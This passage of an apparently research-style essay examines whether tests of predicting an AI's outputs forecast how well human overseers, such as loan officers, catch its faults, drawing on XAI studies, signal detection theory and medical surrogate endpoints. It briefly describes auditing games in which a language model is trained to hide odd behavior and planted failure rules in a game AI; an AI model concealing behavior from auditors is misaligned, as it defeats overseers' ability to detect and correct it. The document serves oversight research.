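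The real explanations could have helped without requiring any knowledge of the AI. Someone who wants to know whether a cook cut an orange can click on the marked stretch of video and look. This makes the AI's answer easier to check, but does little to help her predict its answer about the next video. A loan explanation that linked to the pages of Ana's file with her employment dates could help an officer in the same way, but that help would not raise the explanation's score on a simulation test.

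This interpretation is less certain for two reasons. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups were equally good at predicting the AI, especially as the test had only 20 items. Participants could also have worked out the true answer from the video and given that as their prediction, which would have made the groups look more alike than they were.

It is also unclear whether the real explanations helped people catch the AI's errors, as Nourani and colleagues suggest. People with real explanations agreed with the AI more often than the other groups did. Since the AI was usually right, accepting more of its right answers would have reduced their errors even if they caught none of its mistakes. Separate error rates for the AI's 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones would show whether they also caught more of its mistakes. The study is good evidence that an explanation can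 improve decisions without improving predictions, but weaker evidence that it helps people catch the AI's errors, the part of oversight that matters most to Ana.

### When both improved

The most encouraging result comes from an explainable AI program funded by DARPA, an American defense research agency. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe a study in which people played a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Players commanded marines defending a base and could choose when to let an AI help. Afterward they could study recordings with CAMEL, a system that explained each of the AI's actions by naming the conditions that led to it.

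The researchers had planted failures in the AI. One made it stop attacking and walk toward the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Such failures affected about a third of the attack waves, so a good player had to learn when to rely on the AI and when to take over.

The researchers recorded people's mental models and scores when they played alone, with the AI before explanations, and with the AI after explanations. Mental models and scores both improved after explanations, and the researchers found no evidence that either improved without them. Players became better at judging when the AI would do well and at using it only then. Some also lured enemies out of the bottom left of the map so that the AI would keep working.

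Avoiding that corner is unusually good evidence that knowledge of the AI improved the players' decisions, because more practice at StarCraft would not teach anyone to do it. The players had probably learned the planted rule and used it. In most of the other studies, people could have made better decisions by knowing more about food or apartments.

But the explanations came with a lot of teaching. An experimenter led each participant through a tutorial, had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them contrasting examples of the AI behaving well and badly. A bank that only added charts to its officers' screens could not expect the same benefit. Even with this help, some participants understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

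The test of mental models also covered when the AI would fail, which is closer to an overseer's work than predicting ordinary outputs. Druce and colleagues give no sample size or scores in this paper and refer readers elsewhere for the full findings, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Average improvements on both the test and the game also don't show that the players who learned most about the AI gained most in the game.

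Research outside the program also found that people benefited from knowing where an AI fails. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues in which people who had an accurate picture of an AI's strengths and weaknesses performed better with it, even though the AI was no more accurate.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly measure either prediction or oversight. The experiments by Baer and colleagues and by Hong and Roth tested prediction carefully but included no oversight task. Studies of oversight now examine language models and agents, and tend not to measure prediction.

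*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) is closer to what a bank needs because it measured both understanding and loan decisions in the same 306 people. Participants judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Four of the five groups could explore explanations through a dashboard or a chat. On average, participants decided correctly 64.5 percent of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

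The researchers used two measures that separate good reliance from bad. Both count only cases in which the participant and the AI at first disagreed:

- **Relative positive AI reliance:** of the cases where the AI was right, the share in which the participant switched to its answer.
- **Relative positive self-reliance:** of the cases where the participant was right, the share in which she kept her own answer.

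The self-reliance measure comes close to capturing whether an officer would overturn Ana's rejection. But if the AI errs on three of ten loans, each person has at most three chances to show self-reliance, so the measure can't reliably tell officers apart.

The measure of understanding is a bigger problem. Participants named the three inputs that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers scored how well these matched the inputs that mattered most to the AI. At Ana's bank, an officer who had started rejecting people because of employment gaps would score higher than one who knew about the gap rule but refused to apply it. If such scores were unrelated to good decisions, the bank would learn little about whether understanding helps.

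Studies with language models confirm that people can feel more confident, or rely on an AI more, without making better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed the work of AI agents that operate a computer. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly made their judgments more accurate.

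*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people miss such errors. Its 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and some saw the evidence but misread it. The researchers recorded what people did, where they looked and how they felt. Adding a prediction test beforehand could have shown whether the people who knew what kinds of mistakes the agent makes also ran the right checks.

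*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were much more likely to hand a task over to it. The link held for grammar, travel and image tasks, but was weakest for images. So people act on their expectations of an AI, which must be true for simulation scores to matter at work. But the result concerns how strongly people believed in the AI, not how accurate their beliefs were, and a confident person with false beliefs will delegate the wrong tasks.

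Both kinds of test already exist for overseers that are themselves AI systems. In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to hide some odd behavior and measure how much a tool helps an AI auditor uncover it, much as an officer might search for the gap rule. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adapts this method to measure how much a tool helps an AI agent predict a model's behavior. Researchers could run the same dozen tools through both tests and see whether the rankings agree, at far less cost than with people. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) took a step in this direction by training programs to stand in for people on forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and spotting inputs that an AI should not use.

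### What the experiments can settle

The apartment experiments show that an explanation can improve people's predictions of a model's output without improving their decisions. The experiments were large, assigned people to presentations at random, and gave the same result twice. A bank therefore can't justify a new chart by its simulation scores alone.

The converse, that an explanation can improve decisions only if it improves predictions, is also in doubt. Baer and colleagues defend prediction as a minimal requirement, but the video study looks like an exception. That exception depends on a short test that found no difference, so a longer test might overturn it. It also applies most clearly to explanations that help people check a single answer. StarCraft players had to know in advance when the AI would fail, and explanations improved both their mental models and their results.

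These studies don't show how often the two kinds of test agree. Each study compared two to four ways of presenting an AI, and the researchers chose those presentations for different reasons. Reporting that the tests agreed in one of four studies would be misleading, because the studies measured different things and a weak test's failure to find a difference doesn't show that the tests disagree.

Even less is known about whether an individual's simulation score predicts that person's decisions with AI. In three of the studies the same people did both tasks, but the published comparisons are between group averages. Some of the necessary data may already exist. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports that most evaluations of explanations focus on understanding, trust and performance. Researchers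 who have measured understanding and performance in the same people could report the correlation between them without collecting more data.

Comparing participants' prediction errors with their corrections can be misleading. In the apartment experiments, prediction error is the distance between the model's estimate and a participant's guess of it, and correction is the distance between the model's estimate and the participant's own price. Suppose the model estimates $1.2 million, and a participant who thinks the apartment is worth $900,000 gives that figure for both answers. Her prediction error and her correction are then both $300,000. If many people did this, poor predictors would appear to be good at correcting the model, although they had only ignored it. A fair comparison needs to measure predictions and corrections on different cases, and to include enough cases where the model is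 wrong to measure differences between participants.

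## A study that could show whether a test predicts oversight

To find out whether simulation scores predict oversight, researchers could test overseers on an AI system and later count how many of the system's faults each of them catches at work. In Kane's scheme, this would test the extrapolation inference. Cook and Hatala list correlations with real-life measures among the evidence that can support this inference. The bank with the loan system could run such a study with its own officers.

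### Choosing the overseers and the system

The participants should be people who would do the overseeing in practice. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, these are usually experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures, so the bank should test loan officers. The system should be new to them, so that none already knows the gap rule. They should all have the same authority to overturn decisions and the same time for each file, so that differences in their results depend more on what they know.

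Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring: the right information is available, the overseer notices it, and she interprets it correctly. Researchers should check that the information is available before the study starts. If a file doesn't include an applicant's employment dates, an officer can't see that the system misread them, so missing the error wouldn't be evidence about her understanding.

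### Planting faults

Researchers should decide how to measure oversight before they write the simulation test. Otherwise they may drift toward a measure that resembles the test. They have to plant faults in the system to measure oversight, because nobody knows how many of its natural faults have gone unnoticed.

Many airports already do this. Their software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags and records how many the security officers catch. The rate was 88 percent at the airport studied by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

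The bank could add 400 past applications to each officer's normal queue over ten weeks, or about eight a day. The system's decision would be wrong on 20 of them, which is realistic if it errs on 5 percent of applications. Officers would agree to such checks in advance but would not know which applications were old. The planted decisions would not affect real applicants.

The researchers must also know which decisions are wrong. This is difficult with loans because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) point out in *Explainability in Focus*. The bank could run the system on applications from people who got loans before the bank had it. If the system rejects someone with an eight-month employment gap who repaid in full, that decision is a candidate for a planted fault. One repaid loan could be luck, so experienced officers should also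 agree that the application was sound.

The faults should come from how the system works. If researchers reversed 20 decisions at random, officers could use their knowledge of lending to catch them, but understanding the system would not help. The simulation test would then fail to predict oversight even if it measured understanding perfectly.

Researchers should use several kinds of fault, including missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. Seven of the errors were missed by every reviewer, and he had made all seven by deleting something from the paper. A similar fault at the bank would be an approval based on a file with no proof of income.

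Planted faults can also look artificial. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 airport security officers judged that 34 percent of a sample of planted images showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A loan officer might likewise recognize a planted file by an outdated form. Researchers could check for this before the study begins by asking loan officers from another branch to pick out the planted files.

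### Scoring hits and false alarms

An officer scores a hit when she overturns a faulty decision and makes a false alarm when she overturns a sound one. Researchers need to measure both rates. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so an AI reviewer that objected to nearly everything could have looked excellent.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone tells faulty decisions from sound ones:

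*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(.50) is 0, *z*(.80) is about 0.84 and *z*(.20) is about −0.84. An officer with a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .20 has a *d′* of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. Someone who overturned decisions at random would have a *d′* of 0.

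A second measure, the criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], describes how much evidence an officer wants before she overturns a decision. A higher value means she is more reluctant to overturn. (This is not the criterion that a test is meant to predict.) The three invented officers below have almost the same *d′*.

| Officer | Faults caught, of 20 | Sound decisions overturned, of 380 | *d′* | *c* | *d*ₐ |
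|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 16 (.80) | 76 (.20) | 1.68 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Kim | 10 (.50) | 19 (.05) | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Lou | 19 (.95) | 190 (.50) | 1.64 | −0.82 | 2.08 |

Kim misses half the faults, while Lou overturns half the sound decisions. The bank might not want either of them, so researchers should report hits and false alarms alongside *d′*.

The last column shows why *d′* alone can mislead. It assumes that faulty decisions vary as much as sound ones in how suspicious they look. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this by telling 31 airport security officers to be quicker to call a bag suspicious. Their *d′* fell, although their ability presumably hadn't changed. An alternative measure, *d*ₐ, stayed constant:

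*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

Here *s* is the spread of the harmless cases divided by the spread of the targets. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting *d*ₐ with *s* = .5 as well as *d′*. Lou's *d*ₐ is much better than Kim's. Nobody knows the right value of *s* for loan decisions, but researchers could estimate it by asking officers how confident they are in each decision.

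Another paper titled *Beyond accuracy*, from 2026, shows how an explanation can change how often checkers raise false alarms without changing how often they catch errors. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, each in a correct version and a version with a planted error. The models caught nearly every error with or without an account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation. But as these accounts became more detailed, the most suspicious model went from rejecting 58 percent of the correct recommendations to 96 percent. The errors were too easy to show differences in the ability to detect them, so researchers at the bank should try out their planted faults first and drop any that everyone catches or everyone misses.

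The same study recorded whether a model that rejected a faulty recommendation correctly named the requirement it violated. The bank should record this for its officers too, because an officer who overturns Ana's rejection for an irrelevant reason will not help anyone fix the gap rule.

Researchers should also check that an officer who catches a fault has to do something about it. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had secretly changed. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the AI's accurate scores, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. They seldom changed their own scores afterward, but an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change hers, so this doesn't show that they failed to act. At the bank, a wrongful rejection stands unless the officer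 overturns it, so her response is easier to interpret.

### Why the rate of faults matters

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of blood cells. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells.

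Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons between searches where targets were rare and searches where about half the items contained one. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, a difference of 1.80 standard deviations in the criterion *c*. This figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change.

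If this also holds for loan files, a study in which half the decisions are faulty would give misleading hit rates but a fairly accurate *d′*. However, finding a bad reason in a file is quite different from finding a knife in a bag, so researchers should check this by giving some officers a higher proportion of faulty decisions.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each item whether they had been right. Loan officers rarely get such feedback, so the researchers should not tell them their results until the study is over. Airport security officers do get feedback on planted images, partly because airports use the images for training as well as measurement.

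### The order of the tests

The simulation test has to come before the review of planted files. If it came afterward, officers might do well on it because of what they had learned while reviewing.

| When | What officers do | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Take tests of lending knowledge and general reasoning | What the bank could learn about them without a simulation test |
| Week 1 | Study past decisions, then predict 20 sound and 20 faulty outputs | The simulation score |
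| Week 5 | Predict outputs for new applications, including some from abroad | Whether their knowledge lasts and extends to unusual cases |
| Weeks 6 to 15 | Do their normal work, with 400 past applications mixed in | Oversight performance |
| Week 16 | Describe any patterns of faults and suggest corrections | Whether they can help fix the system |

The researchers would randomly assign officers to study the decisions with bar charts, with similar applications or without explanations. The first two groups would keep their explanations during the ten weeks of review. In the third group, some officers would study the decisions only once, and the rest would study them for as long as the explanation groups do. This restudy control is needed to separate the effect of explanations from that of practice.

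The transfer test in week 5 uses applicants from abroad, which makes it a fairly weak test of transfer. Testing officers on another bank's system would show more, but it might confuse them about the system they are about to oversee.

Taking a simulation test could itself make officers more alert to the system's faults. To find out, researchers could have a random group skip the tests in weeks 1 and 5. If that group caught fewer faults, the bank could use the test as training, whether or not the scores predicted anything.

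### Preregistering the prediction

Before week 1, the researchers should publish the result they expect and how they will calculate it. The study would produce at least four scores for predicting the AI (on sound outputs, on faulty ones, after a delay, and on unusual applicants) and four for oversight (hits, *d′*, *d*ₐ, and faults caught for the right reason), which makes at least 16 correlations. If 16 correlations were independent and none were real, the chance of at least one appearing significant at the .05 level would be 1 − .95¹⁶, or 56 percent.

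The researchers should also state what result would count against their prediction. For example, they might predict that officers with higher simulation scores will have a higher *d′*, with a correlation of about .33, and say that they will consider the test useless for choosing officers if the whole confidence interval lies below .25.

Researchers should calculate the correlation between test and oversight scores separately for each group of officers who had the same explanation, then combine the results. Otherwise, an explanation that raised both scores for everyone who had it could produce a correlation even if the test didn't predict which officers within a group were better at oversight.

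### How many officers the study needs

An officer who can predict half of the system's outputs could easily score .40 or .60 on a 20-item test, because the standard error is √(.50 × .50/20), or .11. Oversight scores are uncertain too. With 20 faulty and 380 sound files, a *d′* of 1.68 has a standard error of about .33, nearly all of it due to the small number of faulty files. If officers' true values of *d′* have a standard deviation of .40, the reliability of the oversight scores is .40²/(.40² + .33²), or about .60.

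Errors in the two measures hide part of the relationship between them, an effect that psychometricians call attenuation:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose the true correlation is .60, the simulation test has a reliability of .50 and the measure of oversight has a reliability of .60. The researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of .60 × √(.50 × .60), or about .33. They need about 70 officers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the usual significance level.

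| True correlation | Reliability of simulation test | Reliability of oversight measure | Expected correlation | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | .50 | .60 | .33 | 70 |
| .60 | .80 | .60 | .42 | 43 |
| .30 | .50 | .60 | .16 | 290 |

An 80-item simulation test, with a reliability of .80, would reduce the number of officers needed by more than a third. Using that many items is worthwhile because making a prediction takes less time than recruiting another officer.

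Even a successful study with 70 officers would give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If it found a correlation of .33, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about .10 to .52. Narrowing the interval to about .10 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 300 officers.

These calculations assume that the 20 faults are independent, but an officer who discovers the gap rule may catch every fault it causes. Five examples each of four kinds of fault would therefore give much less information than 20 independent faults. Planting two examples each of ten kinds would be better. The researchers should also estimate the reliability from their own data, by correlating officers' results on half of the kinds with their results on the other half.

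The study would be even weaker at comparing explanations. With 70 officers divided into four groups, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference in *d′* between two groups only if that difference were nearly .50. That is like raising the hit rate from 80 to 91 percent without increasing false alarms.

### What surgical simulators teach

Medical educators have long studied whether performance on a simulator predicts performance with patients. In 27 pooled studies of doctors, nurses and other health workers, scores on simulated tasks had an average correlation of .51 with measures of how the workers performed with real patients. The average correlation with patient outcomes was only .24 across five studies, with a confidence interval from −.02 to .47.

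Training effects are also smaller in patient care than on the simulator. Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025), in *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, found that training people on simulators until they reached a set standard had a large effect on their skill but small effects on their practice and their patients. A bank should similarly expect a large gain in simulation scores to lead to a smaller gain in faults caught and an even smaller gain in fair treatment of applicants.

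Results also differ between simulators. *Determining the metrics of competence in robotic hysterectomy* reports only a limited correlation between scores on a virtual-reality simulator and ratings of real operations. *Simulation training in vitreoretinal surgery*, a review of simulators for eye surgery, found no evidence that novices' training carried over to the operating room. Evidence for one simulation test of one AI system would therefore not be enough to justify another such test.

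Surgical research also includes randomized trials of the training itself. *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence* lists a 2002 trial of 16 trainee surgeons in which those who had also trained in virtual reality made fewer errors when operating on a real patient. Such a trial shows that the training works, but not that trainees with higher simulator scores become better surgeons.

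The closest precedent for the bank's study comes from breast-cancer screening. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 people who read mammograms and took a test on cases with known answers. Readers who recognized more of the cancers in the test improved more at finding cancers at work (a correlation of .69), but those who were better at clearing healthy women in the test improved less (−.53). Some readers may have become more willing to call an image suspicious, which would lead them to find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. This is hard to distinguish from an increase in skill without false-alarm rates from their daily work.

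Surgical simulators and mammogram-reading tests closely resemble the job. A surgeon makes similar movements on a simulator and on a patient, and a mammogram reader looks for cancer both in the test and at work. A forward simulation test is less like AI oversight, because the person taking it predicts an output, while an overseer judges one. Forward simulation scores will therefore probably predict oversight less well than surgical simulator scores predict performance in surgery.

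### What surrogate endpoints teach

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an early or convenient result that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for heart attacks and strokes. A simulation score is likewise a surrogate for oversight performance.

Medicine has a distinction much like the one between person-level and method-level validity. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* describes individual-level surrogacy, in which patients with better surrogate results also have better final outcomes. In trial-level surrogacy, a treatment's effect on the surrogate is reflected in its effect on the final outcome. Individual-level surrogacy does not guarantee trial-level surrogacy, because a treatment may change only the surrogate.

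The guidelines in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* recommend providing evidence of both. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, trial-level evidence matters most to the bodies that decide which treatments to pay for. A bank choosing an explanation method is in the same position as these bodies.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate should capture a treatment's whole effect on the final outcome. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reports that this was hard to verify in a single trial, mainly because of low statistical power. Researchers now combine several trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

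The same approach for explanations would treat each method as one data point, so the number of officers would matter less than the number of methods. To be significant at the .05 level, the correlation between gains in simulation scores and gains in oversight would have to exceed .878 with five methods, .632 with ten, and .444 with 20. If the true correlation were .70, researchers would need about 14 methods for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, even if they could measure each method's effects perfectly. At 50 officers per method, the study would need 700 officers, far more than most banks could supply, so several research groups would have to pool their results.

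Pooling can create a false correlation if the same officers provide both measures. A group that happened to include unusually capable officers would make its explanation look better on both the simulation test and the review. Researchers could avoid this by giving the simulation test to a random half of each group and the review to the other half. They would then need separate data to assess person-level validity, which requires both measures from the same people.

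Researchers could also borrow a measure from medicine, the surrogate threshold effect, to report the result. *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* describes it as how large an effect on the surrogate must be before researchers can assume an effect on the final outcome. For explanations, it would be the number of points a method must add to simulation scores before a bank can expect officers to catch more faults. The threshold might differ between heatmaps and written explanations, just as some surrogates work differently for different classes of drug. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* presents statistical methods for that situation.

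Medical trials are easier to pool than studies of explanations. Blood pressure and death mean much the same thing in every trial, but each study of explanations tends to use its own AI system, test and definition of good performance. We would learn little from pooling 14 such studies unless the researchers had agreed beforehand on how to measure both prediction and oversight.

### Added predictive value

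A simulation test might predict oversight only because careful, knowledgeable people do well at both. A bank that already tests its loan officers' knowledge of lending needs to know how much adding the simulation test improves the prediction.

Researchers can find out by predicting *d′* from the lending and reasoning tests alone, then adding the simulation score and seeing how much the prediction improves. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is only a lending test. It correlates .40 with *d′* and .50 with the simulation score, and the simulation score correlates .33 with *d′*. The share of variance in *d′* that the two tests explain together is:

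*R*² = (.40² + .33² − 2 × .40 × .33 × .50)/(1 − .50²) = .18

The lending test alone explains 16 percent (.40²) of the variance in oversight performance. The simulation score alone would explain 11 percent, but adding it to the lending test would explain only about two percentage points more. A study would need nearly 300 officers to detect an improvement that small.

*XRIndex* describes a short questionnaire, based on a scale of attention to detail, that explained up to 7 percent of the variance in how well people detected threats in X-ray images. If a similar questionnaire predicted oversight of the loan system equally well, the bank would have little reason to write simulation items.

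Measurement error in the lending test can also make the simulation test look better than it is. If the lending test measures knowledge poorly, adjusting for it removes only part of that knowledge's influence, and the simulation score may still reflect the rest. Researchers should therefore use a long and reliable lending test, or a statistical model that allows for measurement error.

Even if the simulation test added little value, it could still be useful for comparing explanations, because knowledge of lending can't explain a difference between randomly assigned groups, except by chance.

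### Replication and cost

Explanation research has a weak record on sample size and replication. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. According to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), most of those studies did not justify their sample size, and most generalized beyond the people they had tested. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heatmap studies, reports that almost half of the studies it covered had no statistical analyses.

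At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report on, the computer scientist Nava Tintarev said that the field has few replications. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* includes a good example, an experiment run with 221 people and again with 270 that found effects of similar size. The same researchers ran it both times, so a replication by a different team, with its own planted faults, would be a stronger test.

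The full study would take a lot of the officers' time. If each planted file takes six minutes, 400 files take 40 hours per officer, or 2,800 hours for 70 officers. If faults were rarer, with the system erring on only 1 percent of applications, each officer would have to review 2,000 planted files to encounter 20 faults.

### A smaller version

An ordinary laboratory could run a reduced version in two sessions, a week apart, with volunteers instead of loan officers. In the first session, volunteers would learn which applicants tend to repay and pass a short test on it. They would then study the loan system's decisions with one kind of explanation and predict 40 outputs, half of them faulty. In the second session, they would review 120 new decisions, 24 of them faulty, without being told how many faults to expect.

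Doubling the simulation test from 20 items to 40 would raise its reliability from .50 to about .67. If the measure of oversight again had a reliability of .60 and the true correlation were .60, the expected correlation would be .38, and about 52 people would be enough. Nine of the 39 people in Narayan's study of robots did not return for the second session, so the laboratory would need to recruit about 70 people to allow for similar dropout. Paying them $15 an hour for three hours each would cost $3,150.

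Even an observed correlation of zero would be informative. With 52 people, its confidence interval would reach about .27 in either direction. After correction for measurement error, that would make a true correlation above about .43 unlikely.

This version has faults in 20 percent of the decisions, so its hit rates would probably be higher than those of officers at work. Researchers should therefore rely on *d′* and *d*ₐ instead of hit rates. This version would also miss the effects of boredom, workload and long experience. Because everyone sees the same kind of explanation, it could test only person-level validity.

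Several laboratories could test method-level validity together by sharing the loan system, the test items and the planted faults. If seven laboratories each tested two different explanation methods and a group without explanations, they would have the 14 methods needed to detect a strong relationship. To save money, they could first use computer simulations to rule out explanations that are unlikely to help anyone, then test the rest with people. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, programs that stood in for people showed 17 differences between explanations. Only seven of these appeared in the full group of human participants, but 13 appeared in the better-performing half, and none went in the opposite direction.
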